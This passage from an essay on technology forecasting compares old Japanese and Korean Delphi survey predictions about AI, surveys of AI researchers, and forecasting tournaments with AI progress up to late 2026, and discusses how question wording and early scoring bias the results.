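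Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, trace the hype cycle curve to two theories. One describes a wave of expectations that rises and falls. The other is the S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Combining them is a problem because expectation and technical maturity are different quantities, and the height of a single curve can't measure both.

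Bareis and colleagues report a harsher judgement by Arie Rip, a scholar of technology and society, who called the model a "folk theory". The objections are that nobody has validated it empirically, its theoretical basis is weak, and people use its scientific appearance to make their claims about the future seem more authoritative.

The model is also hard to refute. If a technology stays in the trough for thirty years, a defender can say the plateau is still to come. Looking back only at technologies that succeeded makes the curve seem more regular than it is, because it leaves out the ones that never recovered.

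The AI counts fall to zero, as the curve suggests, but then climb to more than three times their earlier peak instead of settling on a plateau. Bareis and colleagues describe an alternative, the "hype helix", which Roberson and colleagues developed from national strategies for quantum technology. In it, hype keeps returning as scientists, politicians and industry renew their promises. This is closer to the history of AI, though almost any series with more than one peak would fit it. The counts also measure which topics committees found worth asking about, which need not match how soon experts expected them to be realized. A forecaster who knew for certain that AI was at a peak would still not know how many years to add to the experts' dates.

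## What the national surveys said about artificial intelligence

Experts in the national surveys described many of today's uses of AI decades ahead, including programming by voice and an electronic secretary. Some of their dates were close, but one was more than 25 years too early. Almost none of the survey topics described large language models, the technology that has since made many of these uses possible. These programs are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies have built assistants such as ChatGPT on them.

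### Ten forecasts and their outcomes

The ten topics in the table come from five surveys. Yokoo gives the wording, date and verdict for the Japanese topics of 1977 and 1992. The Korean topics come from *제1회 과학기술예측조사(1995∼2015년)* (1994), a report on South Korea's first survey, and their dates are for Korea. For 116 of the 125 topics in computing and electronics, experts expected the technology in Korea no more than four years later than in the world as a whole. The dates from Japan's 2005 survey come from NISTEP's 2005 report and are for use in society rather than for the first working version. For Japan's tenth survey, NISTEP's *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測* (2015) says only that the dates for self-driving technologies clustered around 2020.

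Choi and Choi report the Korean verdicts only as totals, and the 2022 Japanese assessment covered no survey after 2001, so seven topics have a dash instead of an official verdict. The last column compares each topic with what AI products and researchers can do in late 2026.

| Topic | Survey | Forecast date | Official verdict | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming by voice becomes practical | Japan, 1977 | 1996 | Not realised: low need | People describe a program aloud and AI writes it |
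| Better checking allows fast development of large, error-free software | Japan, 1992 | 2009 | Not realised: technical difficulty | Fast, but not free of errors |
| AI that mimics the thought process in the brain | Japan, 1992 | 2017 | Partly realised | Depends on the meaning of "mimics" |
| Automatic inspection of complex products such as cars and video recorders | Korea, 1994 | 2003 | – | Common in factories |
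| A computer that recognises and produces speech | Korea, 1994 | 2004 | – | On nearly every phone |
| Design of proteins with a chosen function | Korea, 1994 | 2009 | – | Researchers do this with AI |
| The web as an encyclopedia that summarises and answers questions | Japan, 2005 | 2014 | – | An everyday use of AI assistants |
| Automatic checks that understand content harmful to young people | Japan, 2005 | 2015 | – | Widely used, with many mistakes |
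| An electronic secretary in general use | Japan, 2005 | 2016 | – | On most phones |
| Self-driving cars (several topics) | Japan, 2015 | About 2020 | – | Driverless taxis in some cities, but most cars need a driver |

These ten topics are too few and too unevenly chosen to give a success rate. Yokoo chose the topics from 1977 and 1992 as examples of failure or early success. The three from 2005 were in the top ten for how quickly experts expected them to move from working technology to use in society.

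The German survey of 1993 adds little to this list. It reused nearly all the Japanese topics of 1992, including at least 11 of the 14 that mention AI, and its forecast dates were similar overall.

### Late, on time or half true

Programming by voice took the longest, about 46 years instead of the predicted 19, a stretch factor of 2.4. In 2009 the panels attributed its absence to low need, which seemed reasonable when speaking to a computer meant dictating code, something few programmers wanted to do. Since about 2023, people have been able to describe a program aloud and have a language model write it, which many people wanted.

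The forecast of fast, error-free software has come half true. A language model can write a large program in hours, but the program usually contains errors. Experts expected a wait of 17 years and 34 have passed, so the stretch factor is already at least 2. They expected better checking to speed up the work, but the speed came from programs that write code. A panel could now reasonably call the topic partly realised, although a hospital or an airline would care most about the unmet requirement that the software be free of errors.

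The experts surveyed in 2005 were more accurate about the electronic secretary, a device that would manage a schedule, look things up in databases, recognise speech and handle vague searches. Apple put a voice assistant on its phones in 2011, and by 2016 most new smartphones had one, so their predicted date was about right.

It is harder to say when the web became an encyclopedia that answers questions. By 2014 search engines could answer simple factual questions directly, but they couldn't summarise several sources on any subject a user chose. Language models connected to the web have done this since about 2023. The stretch factor is 1 if answering simple questions is enough and 2 if summarising sources is also required.

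Experts expected both technologies to come into use in society a little over four years after a working version existed. The actual gaps have varied much more. ChatGPT had tens of millions of users within months, because people needed only a phone or computer they already owned. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, when the tenth survey's experts had expected the technology, but six years later most cars still need a driver. Driverless taxi companies need new vehicles and permission to put them on the road.

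The Korean forecast for protein design was accurate on a loose reading. The forecast was about Korea, but researchers in the United States had designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature by 2003 and working enzymes by 2008. AI has since made such work much easier. The Korean survey also covered predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, though the report gives no date for this. Respondents thought the main obstacle was a shortage of researchers. DeepMind's program AlphaFold, trained on protein shapes that scientists had already worked out, largely solved the problem in 2020.

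### One technology behind many topics

Committees wrote a separate topic for each product. 岸本 and 富澤 list an AI that suggests ideas in conversation (1992 and 1997), a teaching AI with the knowledge of a veteran teacher (1987 and 1992) and a home AI that advises parents and children (1987). Language models now do all of this, with varying success, and also write programs and answer questions.

A scorer in 2021 would probably have marked most of these topics as unrealised or only partly realised, but by 2024 could have marked several as realised. The number of successes can therefore jump when one general technology arrives, and a panel that dates each topic separately cannot express that possibility.

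The wordings also suggest how the committees expected AI to work. In the 1980s AI often meant expert systems, programs that follow rules supplied by specialists, and the teaching AI fits that idea. Other topics depended on biology. One, an AI that joins computer chips to living cells, appeared in four consecutive Japanese surveys from 1987 to 2001. The Korean survey had a topic about explaining human memory, recognition and learning well enough to model them in computers, and more than 80 per cent of respondents saw technical difficulty as its main obstacle. The developers of language models avoided that obstacle by using huge amounts of text and computing power, without first having to explain how people think.

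Experts' importance ratings did not predict well what people would use. In 1987 they rated a robot that works in space 90 out of 100 and AI for safe aircraft take-off and landing 89. They rated the home adviser for parents and children 30, the lowest of all 122 AI topics, yet many people now ask AI for personal advice. The teaching AI and the conversational source of ideas scored only about 50. Although the experts were rating importance to Japan rather than likely popularity, a planner who ignored the low-rated topics would have ignored most of those that resemble ChatGPT.

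A keyword search finds only one AI topic in the 2005 survey, but that survey included the electronic secretary, the question-answering web and the filter that understands harmful content. Committees still wrote topics about intelligent machines during the lull, but seldom called them AI.

### AI that mimics the thought process in the brain

In 1992 experts forecast that somebody would develop AI "that mimics the thought process in the brain" by 2017. At the end of 2009, about eight years before the forecast date, the panels judged this partly realised. Yokoo's table does not list the achievement behind that judgement. By 2009 a computer had beaten the world chess champion and others could recognise speech fairly well, but none could hold a sensible open-ended conversation.

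Whether the forecast was early or late depends on what "mimics" means.

| Meaning of "mimics" | When it came true | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|
| Uses simplified artificial nerve cells | Before the survey | None, since it already existed |
| Reasons about unfamiliar problems in words, as people do | About 2022 to 2024 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Works in the same way as the brain | Not by late 2026 | More than 1.3 |

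The experts can hardly have meant the first of these, because researchers had been building artificial neural networks since the 1950s, but it is less clear which of the others they meant. They forecast AI that mimicked thought by 2017 and a scientific explanation of how thought relates to nerve cell activity by 2018. Someone who took "mimics" to mean copying the brain's mechanism should have expected the explanation to come first. The one-year difference could be chance, or the experts may have thought, correctly, that AI could imitate thought without anyone having explained it.

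A panel could have defended the verdict "partly realised" in 1992, in 2009 or today, so it cannot be used to judge whether 2017 was a good forecast. Yokoo nevertheless lists the topic among thirteen examples of technologies that came more than five years early. If the experts meant reasoning in words, they were five to seven years too optimistic.

The next official assessment did not revisit the verdict because, according to 未来工学研究所's *アニュアルレポート 2022* (2023), it covered only the 1992 topics that earlier judges had marked as unrealised. Vague topics can also inflate a success rate if scorers follow NISTEP's 2004 rule, which counts successes but not failures among topics that are not yet due.

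AI topics are especially prone to vagueness because words such as "think" and "understand" have no agreed test. An AI topic as easy to score as the solar cell topic of 1971 would name a task and a standard, such as a program that matches the average medical graduate on a licensing exam it has not seen before. Experts might still get the date wrong, but judges would agree on when a program had met the standard. But a precise test may not measure what people care about, since a program could pass the exam and still be of little use on a hospital ward.

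### What experts expected in 2015 and 2019

The 2015 and 2019 surveys included several future uses of language models, but no single model that could do them all. Experts answered the 2015 survey in September 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Six of its topics mentioned AI, and the closest to a language model was an AI that understands what people say and joins in the conversation. The other five were AIs that teach foreign languages, propose settlements in disputes, referee sport, or help family doctors with early diagnosis, and a portable AI the size of a lunch box.

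According to NISTEP, experts on average expected about 95 per cent of the survey's 114 computing topics to be technically possible by 2025. The conversational AI was very probably one of them, and if so, the experts were right that it would exist by then.

However, the experts gave the AI topics as a group modest ratings, both for importance and for Japan's international standing. Five of the ten computing topics they rated highest concerned high-performance computing and big data. These became the main ingredients of language models, which the experts did not foresee.

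The early dates surprised the organisers, who had written the topics with the years up to 2050 in mind. NISTEP's explanation is that computing changes too fast for experts to judge with confidence more than 10 to 15 years ahead. The averages also leave out everyone who answered "will not be realised" or "don't know", which was many people for some topics. The dates therefore don't necessarily mean that experts thought computing would have little left to achieve after 2030.

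Experts answered the next survey between February and June 2019, about a year before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. By then committees had spread AI topics across medicine, farming and construction. Some topics described tasks that language models now do, such as writing legal documents, doing secretarial work and supporting policy-making. Others described possible consequences, including the spread of false information and a society in which AI is so common that 30 per cent of working-age people don't work. But in the short wordings that 岸本 and 富澤 give, a separate system still handles each kind of office work.

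In NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 S&T Foresight 2019 総合報告書* (2019), the areas of computing that experts considered most important were putting technology to use in society, security and privacy, connected devices and robots, and networks. Data science and AI formed a separate area, where experts mainly stressed the need to train more people. The AI topic with the highest rating was a robot to relieve the shortage of farm workers, at 89, while topics on legal documents and secretarial work got 72 and 73. Language models have changed office work sooner than robots have changed farming, although the order made sense in a country short of farm workers.

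NISTEP's staff were already using artificial intelligence on a small scale. They used machine-learning and language-processing programs to sort the 702 topics of the 2019 survey into 32 groups. Experts then used these groups to look for promising areas of research.

### General-purpose AI in the twelfth survey

Experts answered the twelfth survey in the summer of 2024, when language models were already in wide use. The computing section, called "ICT and Analytics" in 2015, was now "AI, ICT, Analytics and Services". When NISTEP asked experts between 2020 and 2023 which technologies they were watching, specialists from many fields outside computing also named AI.

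Three of the survey's 44 AI topics concern AI that could equal or surpass human experts.

| Topic | Importance | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI better than experts | 79 | AI beats experts at some hard tasks but still needs human direction in much ordinary work |
| AI that forms hypotheses and tests or proves them | 72 | AI has proved open mathematical conjectures, but people still run most laboratory experiments |
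| Measures to deal with a singularity, when AI surpasses humans | 78 | Governments are discussing rules but have no agreed system |

岸本 and 富澤 give the importance ratings for these topics but not the forecast dates, which are in the Delphi results NISTEP published in May 2025. Interpreting those dates depends on NISTEP's definition of technical realisation, which is the time when, anywhere in the world, a technology performs as intended or researchers in a laboratory can see how to develop it. For general-purpose AI, technical realisation could come years before a system outperforms experts in practice.

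Social realisation means realisation in Japan. For a product, this is wide use or availability, and for a topic such as the singularity measures, it can be the year when institutions or ethical rules are in place. Respondents chose from five-year bands, such as "2031 to 2035", so a forecast date of 2033 would mean little more than "in the early to mid-2030s".

Respondents could also choose any topic in any field. NISTEP's example of "low" expertise is having read a specialist book or heard an expert talk on the subject. Nearly every scientist has heard something about general-purpose AI, so people with little expertise may well outnumber AI researchers among those who predicted when it would arrive.

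These topics could be as hard to score as the 1992 forecast about thought. "Better than experts" doesn't specify which experts or which tasks. An AI that proves a theorem satisfies one reading of the topic about hypotheses, but another reading requires it to plan and carry out laboratory experiments. A panel that checks the survey in the 2040s could easily call both topics partly realised, whatever has happened by then.

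None of the three was among the highest-rated AI topics, about half of which scored 80 or more. Two topics shared the top score of 86: AI that drafts and compares designs for infrastructure, and the use of AI to create jobs and halve working hours. If AI halved working hours across the economy, that would be closer to transforming society than passing any single test would be.

In 2019 experts gave a rating of only 62 to a society in which 30 per cent of working-age people don't work, although this might reduce total working time less than halving everyone's hours would. Different people answered the two surveys, and losing a job is not the same as working shorter hours. Still, experts may have rated the later topic, on halved hours, higher partly because its wording presents the loss of work as a benefit.

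## How recent expert forecasts of AI have scored

AI researchers and trained forecasters have recently tended to overestimate how long AI would take to progress in mathematics, programming and written tests, the opposite of the mistake experts made in the old national surveys. In 2023, for example, AI researchers estimated an even chance that AI would solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, and researchers proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026. Forecasts about driverless vehicles have been too early, as many old transport forecasts were. But most of the recent forecasts have not reached their dates, and the first results make forecasters look more pessimistic than they were.

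### Early predictions of human-level AI

The best-known early predictions gave dates that were far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Machines still couldn't in late 2026, 61 years later, so the stretch factor is at least 3.

Other people at the time were more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie polled the participants of a lecture series at University College London, and most thought that something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Their estimate of 2022 or later was reasonable. People still quote Simon because his prediction was bold and wrong, so a list of famous quotations makes early experts look worse than a poll does.

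Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 review, *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions made since 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. The predicted date kept receding, as it did for a treatment against metastasis. But people had chosen to publish most of these predictions, and someone who expects no human-level AI for a century has less reason to publish.

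Surveys from the 2010s gave later dates. Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median answer gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, so it is too early to score the forecast.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys of AI researchers began in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people (21 per cent) replied. They mainly asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopted them.

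Grace and others repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both surveys. The 2023 survey covered authors from six conferences and journals. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues had asked a similar group a similar question, as reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of human-level AI by | Years ahead |
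|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 524 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

Grace and colleagues calculate these dates differently from a Delphi median. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as "10 per cent by 2030". The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average all the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. A minority that expects a breakthrough soon therefore raises the average probability for the early years, whereas a Delphi median can hide such a minority, as it may have done with cloning. But Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging depend on the analyst's judgement.

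The forecast date for human-level AI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shortened by about seven years in six years. In the metastasis forecasts, by contrast, the wait stayed the same. The date for human-level AI then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The researchers' dates for specific tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so smaller shifts were likely, but one year out of ten is still a much smaller change than 13 out of 38. Researchers may have concluded that the general approach would go further than they had thought. They may also have been influenced by the excitement of 2023, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

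*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent those who are optimistic about their field. Only 15 per cent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. But the team kept the invitation vague and paid respondents $50, and only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. People who had studied in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others and were less likely to reply, so their under-representation made the published date slightly later.

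In 2016, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a researcher's answer, so the more eminent researchers did not give earlier dates. This doesn't contradict Tichy's finding that specialists are more optimistic than other respondents, because everyone in these surveys was a specialist.

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 its results were still "coming soon", according to Grace, in *FAQ*.

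### The milestones in late 2026

The surveys also asked about narrower milestones. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, and about 250 people gave estimates for each. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-equipped laboratories could make AI do it within a year if it chose to. Milestones are easier to score as met than as missed, because one demonstration shows that a task is feasible, while the lack of one may only mean that nobody has tried.

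The table gives the dates by which researchers saw an even chance. Those for 2016 come from the first survey, and the dates from 2040 onwards come from the preprint of the later paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). "By 2028" and "by 2033" mean that year or earlier.

| Milestone | Survey | Even chance | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent person untrained in translation | 2016 | 2024 | Met by about 2023 |
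| Write a school essay that gets a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than people | 2016 | 2027 | Driverless on a few routes only |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 | By 2028 | Met |
| Find and fix a security flaw in widely used open-source software | 2023 | By 2033 | Met |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not met |
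| Run a machine-learning study and write a paper fit for a leading conference | 2023 | 2042 | Arguable: AI does much of this work, usually with human direction |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Proves them, but people often choose the problems |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem | 2023 | 2050 | Met: the Riemann hypothesis |

The last forecast missed by the most. Researchers expected the result to take 27 years and it took three, a stretch factor of about 0.1. The survey's wording requires AI to solve the problem without further human input, so whether the result strictly qualifies depends on how much the mathematicians contributed. But AI settled several other long-standing problems in 2026, and even if it took another five years to work without human input, the stretch factor would be only 0.3.

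The 2016 forecasts about language were much better. Researchers expected AI to write a good school essay in about ten years and to translate at the required level in about eight, and it could do both after about seven. In 2022 and 2023, they gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the surveys. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python programs by about 2027, but within a year language models were writing them for millions of people.

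The researchers also misjudged AI's progress at their own kind of work. In 2016 they expected the job of AI researcher to take roughly 80 to 120 years to automate, depending on where the respondent had studied, and the job of surgeon only 30 to 50. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which existing occupation would be among the last for AI to take over, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. AI has since advanced especially fast at programming and proving theorems.

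One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof or test a program. AI can therefore practise on millions of problems and learn from its mistakes, which is harder to do with house wiring. The researchers may have judged each task by how hard it is for people.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. The format was closer to RAND's original Delphi, in which experts had to defend unusual answers, than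 to the national surveys.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Four of those 38 concerned AI, and the table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
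|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A single outcome given a 20 per cent chance is weak evidence of error, but both groups underestimated progress four times. If the four outcomes were independent, the specialists' figures would imply about a one in 500 chance of all of them happening, but better language models raised all the scores together. If one advance was enough to produce all four, the chance would be as high as 8.6 per cent, the specialists' figure for the least likely outcome. The specialists' error therefore looks real but moderate, while the superforecasters'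 was larger.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the specialists' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the specialists had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

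The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. This fits Tichy's finding about specialists and the results of the old Japanese surveys, where forecasts did well on computing and badly on energy.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The institute notes that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favour simple rules. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the Mathematical Olympiad, though.

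### One-year forecasts and the expert panel

Forecasts made only a year ahead have been closer. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted the year-end values of several measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. The starting scores include those of o3, an OpenAI model announced in December 2024.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
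|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
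| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the five tests, forecasters were almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. Their largest error was on Cybench, where Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending its trend. Although half of the forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030, 17 years earlier than the date from the 2023 survey of researchers, the group underestimated revenue by almost half.

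People who expected human-level AI before 2030 did about as well on these questions as people who expected it later. Short-term accuracy in the tournament was also unrelated to views about long-term risk. Accurately forecasting next year's test scores is therefore little evidence that someone is right about transformative AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public. Only a few of the panel's forecasts can be compared with events so far, and in the clearest cases it predicted slower progress than occurred.

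The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The panel expected AI to score 14 per cent on the hard problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the panel expected.

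Another forecast concerned the length of software tasks that AI can finish four times out of five, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). More than four fifths of the expected rise had happened within three weeks.

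The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) also reports the panel's forecasts for the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. In August and September 2025 the experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance for 2040 at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. The proof came about fourteen months after the survey. The panel's forecast was still much closer than that of the researchers of 2023, although its question was easier because it allowed for human help.

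### Driverless vehicles and economic effects

Forecasts about driverless vehicles have followed the older pattern, in which the predicted date gets later as time passes. In 2016 the AI researchers predicted that AI would be able to drive trucks in 11 years, and in 2023 they predicted it would take another 12, until about 2035.

The dates for surgeons and shop assistants were also later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. The three jobs whose dates moved later all involve physical work or dealing with people in person. The truck forecast can't count as missed until 2027 has passed. But driving a truck means coping with rare situations on real roads, where a mistake can kill someone, so a system that works nearly all the time is not good enough to replace the driver.

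There is less evidence about economic effects. In the 2025 exercise, some forecasters expected job losses to help make AI a leading public worry, which hadn't happened by the end of the year. But nearly everyone underestimated the AI companies' revenue, which can grow quickly long before the whole economy produces much more. The tournament has questions on employment and on software's share of the American economy, but nobody can score them until 2030.

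### How the wording changes the answer

Experts give very different dates depending on the form of the question. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, half of the respondents were given a probability and asked for a year, for example the year by which human-level AI was 50 per cent likely. The other half were given a year and asked for a probability. Both versions should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 answers to the first gave a 50 per cent chance by 2040, and answers to the second gave the same chance by 2057.

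Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the researchers weight them equally and get 2047. National Delphi surveys also ask experts to name a year, so 2040 is probably the fairer comparison.

The gap between forecasts for tasks and for jobs is even larger. A separate group of respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 they gave this an even chance of happening by 2116, 69 years later than the even-chance date for every task. Yet a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks.

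Grace and colleagues can't fully explain this. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and thinking about the actual work in those jobs may have made full automation seem more distant. Some people may also have been thinking about adoption, despite instructions not to. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people in 24 years or in 93, depending on which of the two questions it cited.

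Wording affects estimates of very small probabilities even more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the form of the question. They were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 need similar care. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in their occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 75 per cent chance by 2065. But 2050 leaves out the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the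 conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 62.5 = 50), in roughly 2057.

The same experts also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040. On average they gave a 35 per cent chance that it would be comparable to that of agriculture or greater, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. Yet their answers about general intelligence imply only about a 20 per cent chance of achieving it by 2039 (0.8 × 25 per cent). Both estimates could be right if AI can transform society before it surpasses professionals in every field. Experts may also give higher numbers when asked about impact than when asked about a demanding list of abilities.

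### Why the first results are biased

As with Japan's fifth survey, an early check of long-range forecasts can score only the events that happened soon. One forecast from 2023, for the Riemann hypothesis, has already turned out to be much too late. If AI can't wire a house until 2070, the forecast of 2040 will have been much too early, but that forecast can't be scored yet.

The early results are misleading even if the experts are exactly right about the odds. Suppose they forecast when 100 milestones will arrive, and each has an even chance of arriving within 20 years, with the same chance every year. About ten will arrive in the first three years, at least 17 years ahead of their forecast dates. Someone who looks only at those ten will conclude that the experts' dates were much too late.

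A better test is to compare the number of milestones met with the number expected by now. In 2023, researchers placed six of their 39 tasks more than ten years ahead, at 12, 12, 17, 19, 22 and 27 years. If each task had a constant yearly chance of becoming feasible, about 0.7 of the six would be expected after three years, so the solution of one famous problem is not very surprising by itself. If a judge also counted the theorems and the machine-learning paper as met, three out of six would be much stronger evidence that the dates were too late, although the same improvement in AI probably helped with all three.

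Questions about a fixed date avoid most of this bias, because they resolve on that date however fast progress is. The tournament's questions about test scores had fixed dates. Its question about the Olympiad asked for a year, so it could be settled by 2025 only if AI had already succeeded. Without the Olympiad question, the average probability given to the actual outcomes rises from 25 to 30 per cent for the specialists and from 10 to 12 per cent for the superforecasters. Forecasters still underestimated the speed of progress, but their error is much closer to that of the one-year forecasts than to that of the Riemann hypothesis forecasts, where the wait was a ninth of what researchers expected.

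The 2016 survey now allows a fairer test over a longer period. Researchers gave 20 of its 32 milestones at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, a period that ended in the summer of 2026. Checking all 20, including the obscure ones about video games and toy bricks, would count milestones reached late as well as those reached early. If the forecasts were well calibrated, somewhat more than half of the 20 should be feasible by now.

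## Deciding whether the old record applies to transformative AI

The old surveys are a better guide to when AI will have widespread effects than to when it will gain particular abilities. Like earlier technologies, AI needs customers, permission and money before it can change daily life. The surveys are a weaker guide to its abilities because computing power and investment have grown far faster in AI than in most fields the old panels forecast, and because AI now does part of the work of improving AI.

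### The reference-class problem

A forecaster can start from the details of a case (the inside view) or from the results of similar cases (the outside view). *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) illustrates the difference with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum. The members, including a curriculum expert, expected to finish in about two years. When someone then asked the expert how similar teams had done, the expert said that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team took eight years, and the expert had already known how the other teams had done when making the original estimate.

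The outside view needs a reference class, and the choice of class can determine the forecast. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) traces the term to Hans Reichenbach in 1949 and says that a good class depends on what is being forecast. Transformative AI fits several classes. Most technologies arrived later than national panels forecast, but forecasts about computing did better than most, and recent forecasts of AI test scores were mostly too low. Economic revolutions are another possible class, but it has only about two members, and no panel forecast either. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends the outside view for most projects but accepts that it may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent.

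*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a more abstract approach, which counts past attempts instead of comparing technologies. It builds on Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance that something will work when it never has before. In the simplest version, the next attempt after *n* failures has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success, and the chance of at least one success reaches 50% by the time the total number of attempts has roughly doubled.

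If each year since 1956, when AI research became a field, counts as one attempt at transformative AI, there have been 70 failures, and transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within about 70 years. If an attempt is instead a fixed amount of research, and the total amount of research done doubles every five years, it has an even chance of arriving within five years. Published estimates are closer together, but still range from the 2030s to mid-century depending on such choices.

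It is more useful to ask why the forecasts in a class went wrong, and whether the same causes are at work in AI.

### Judgement, incentives and attention

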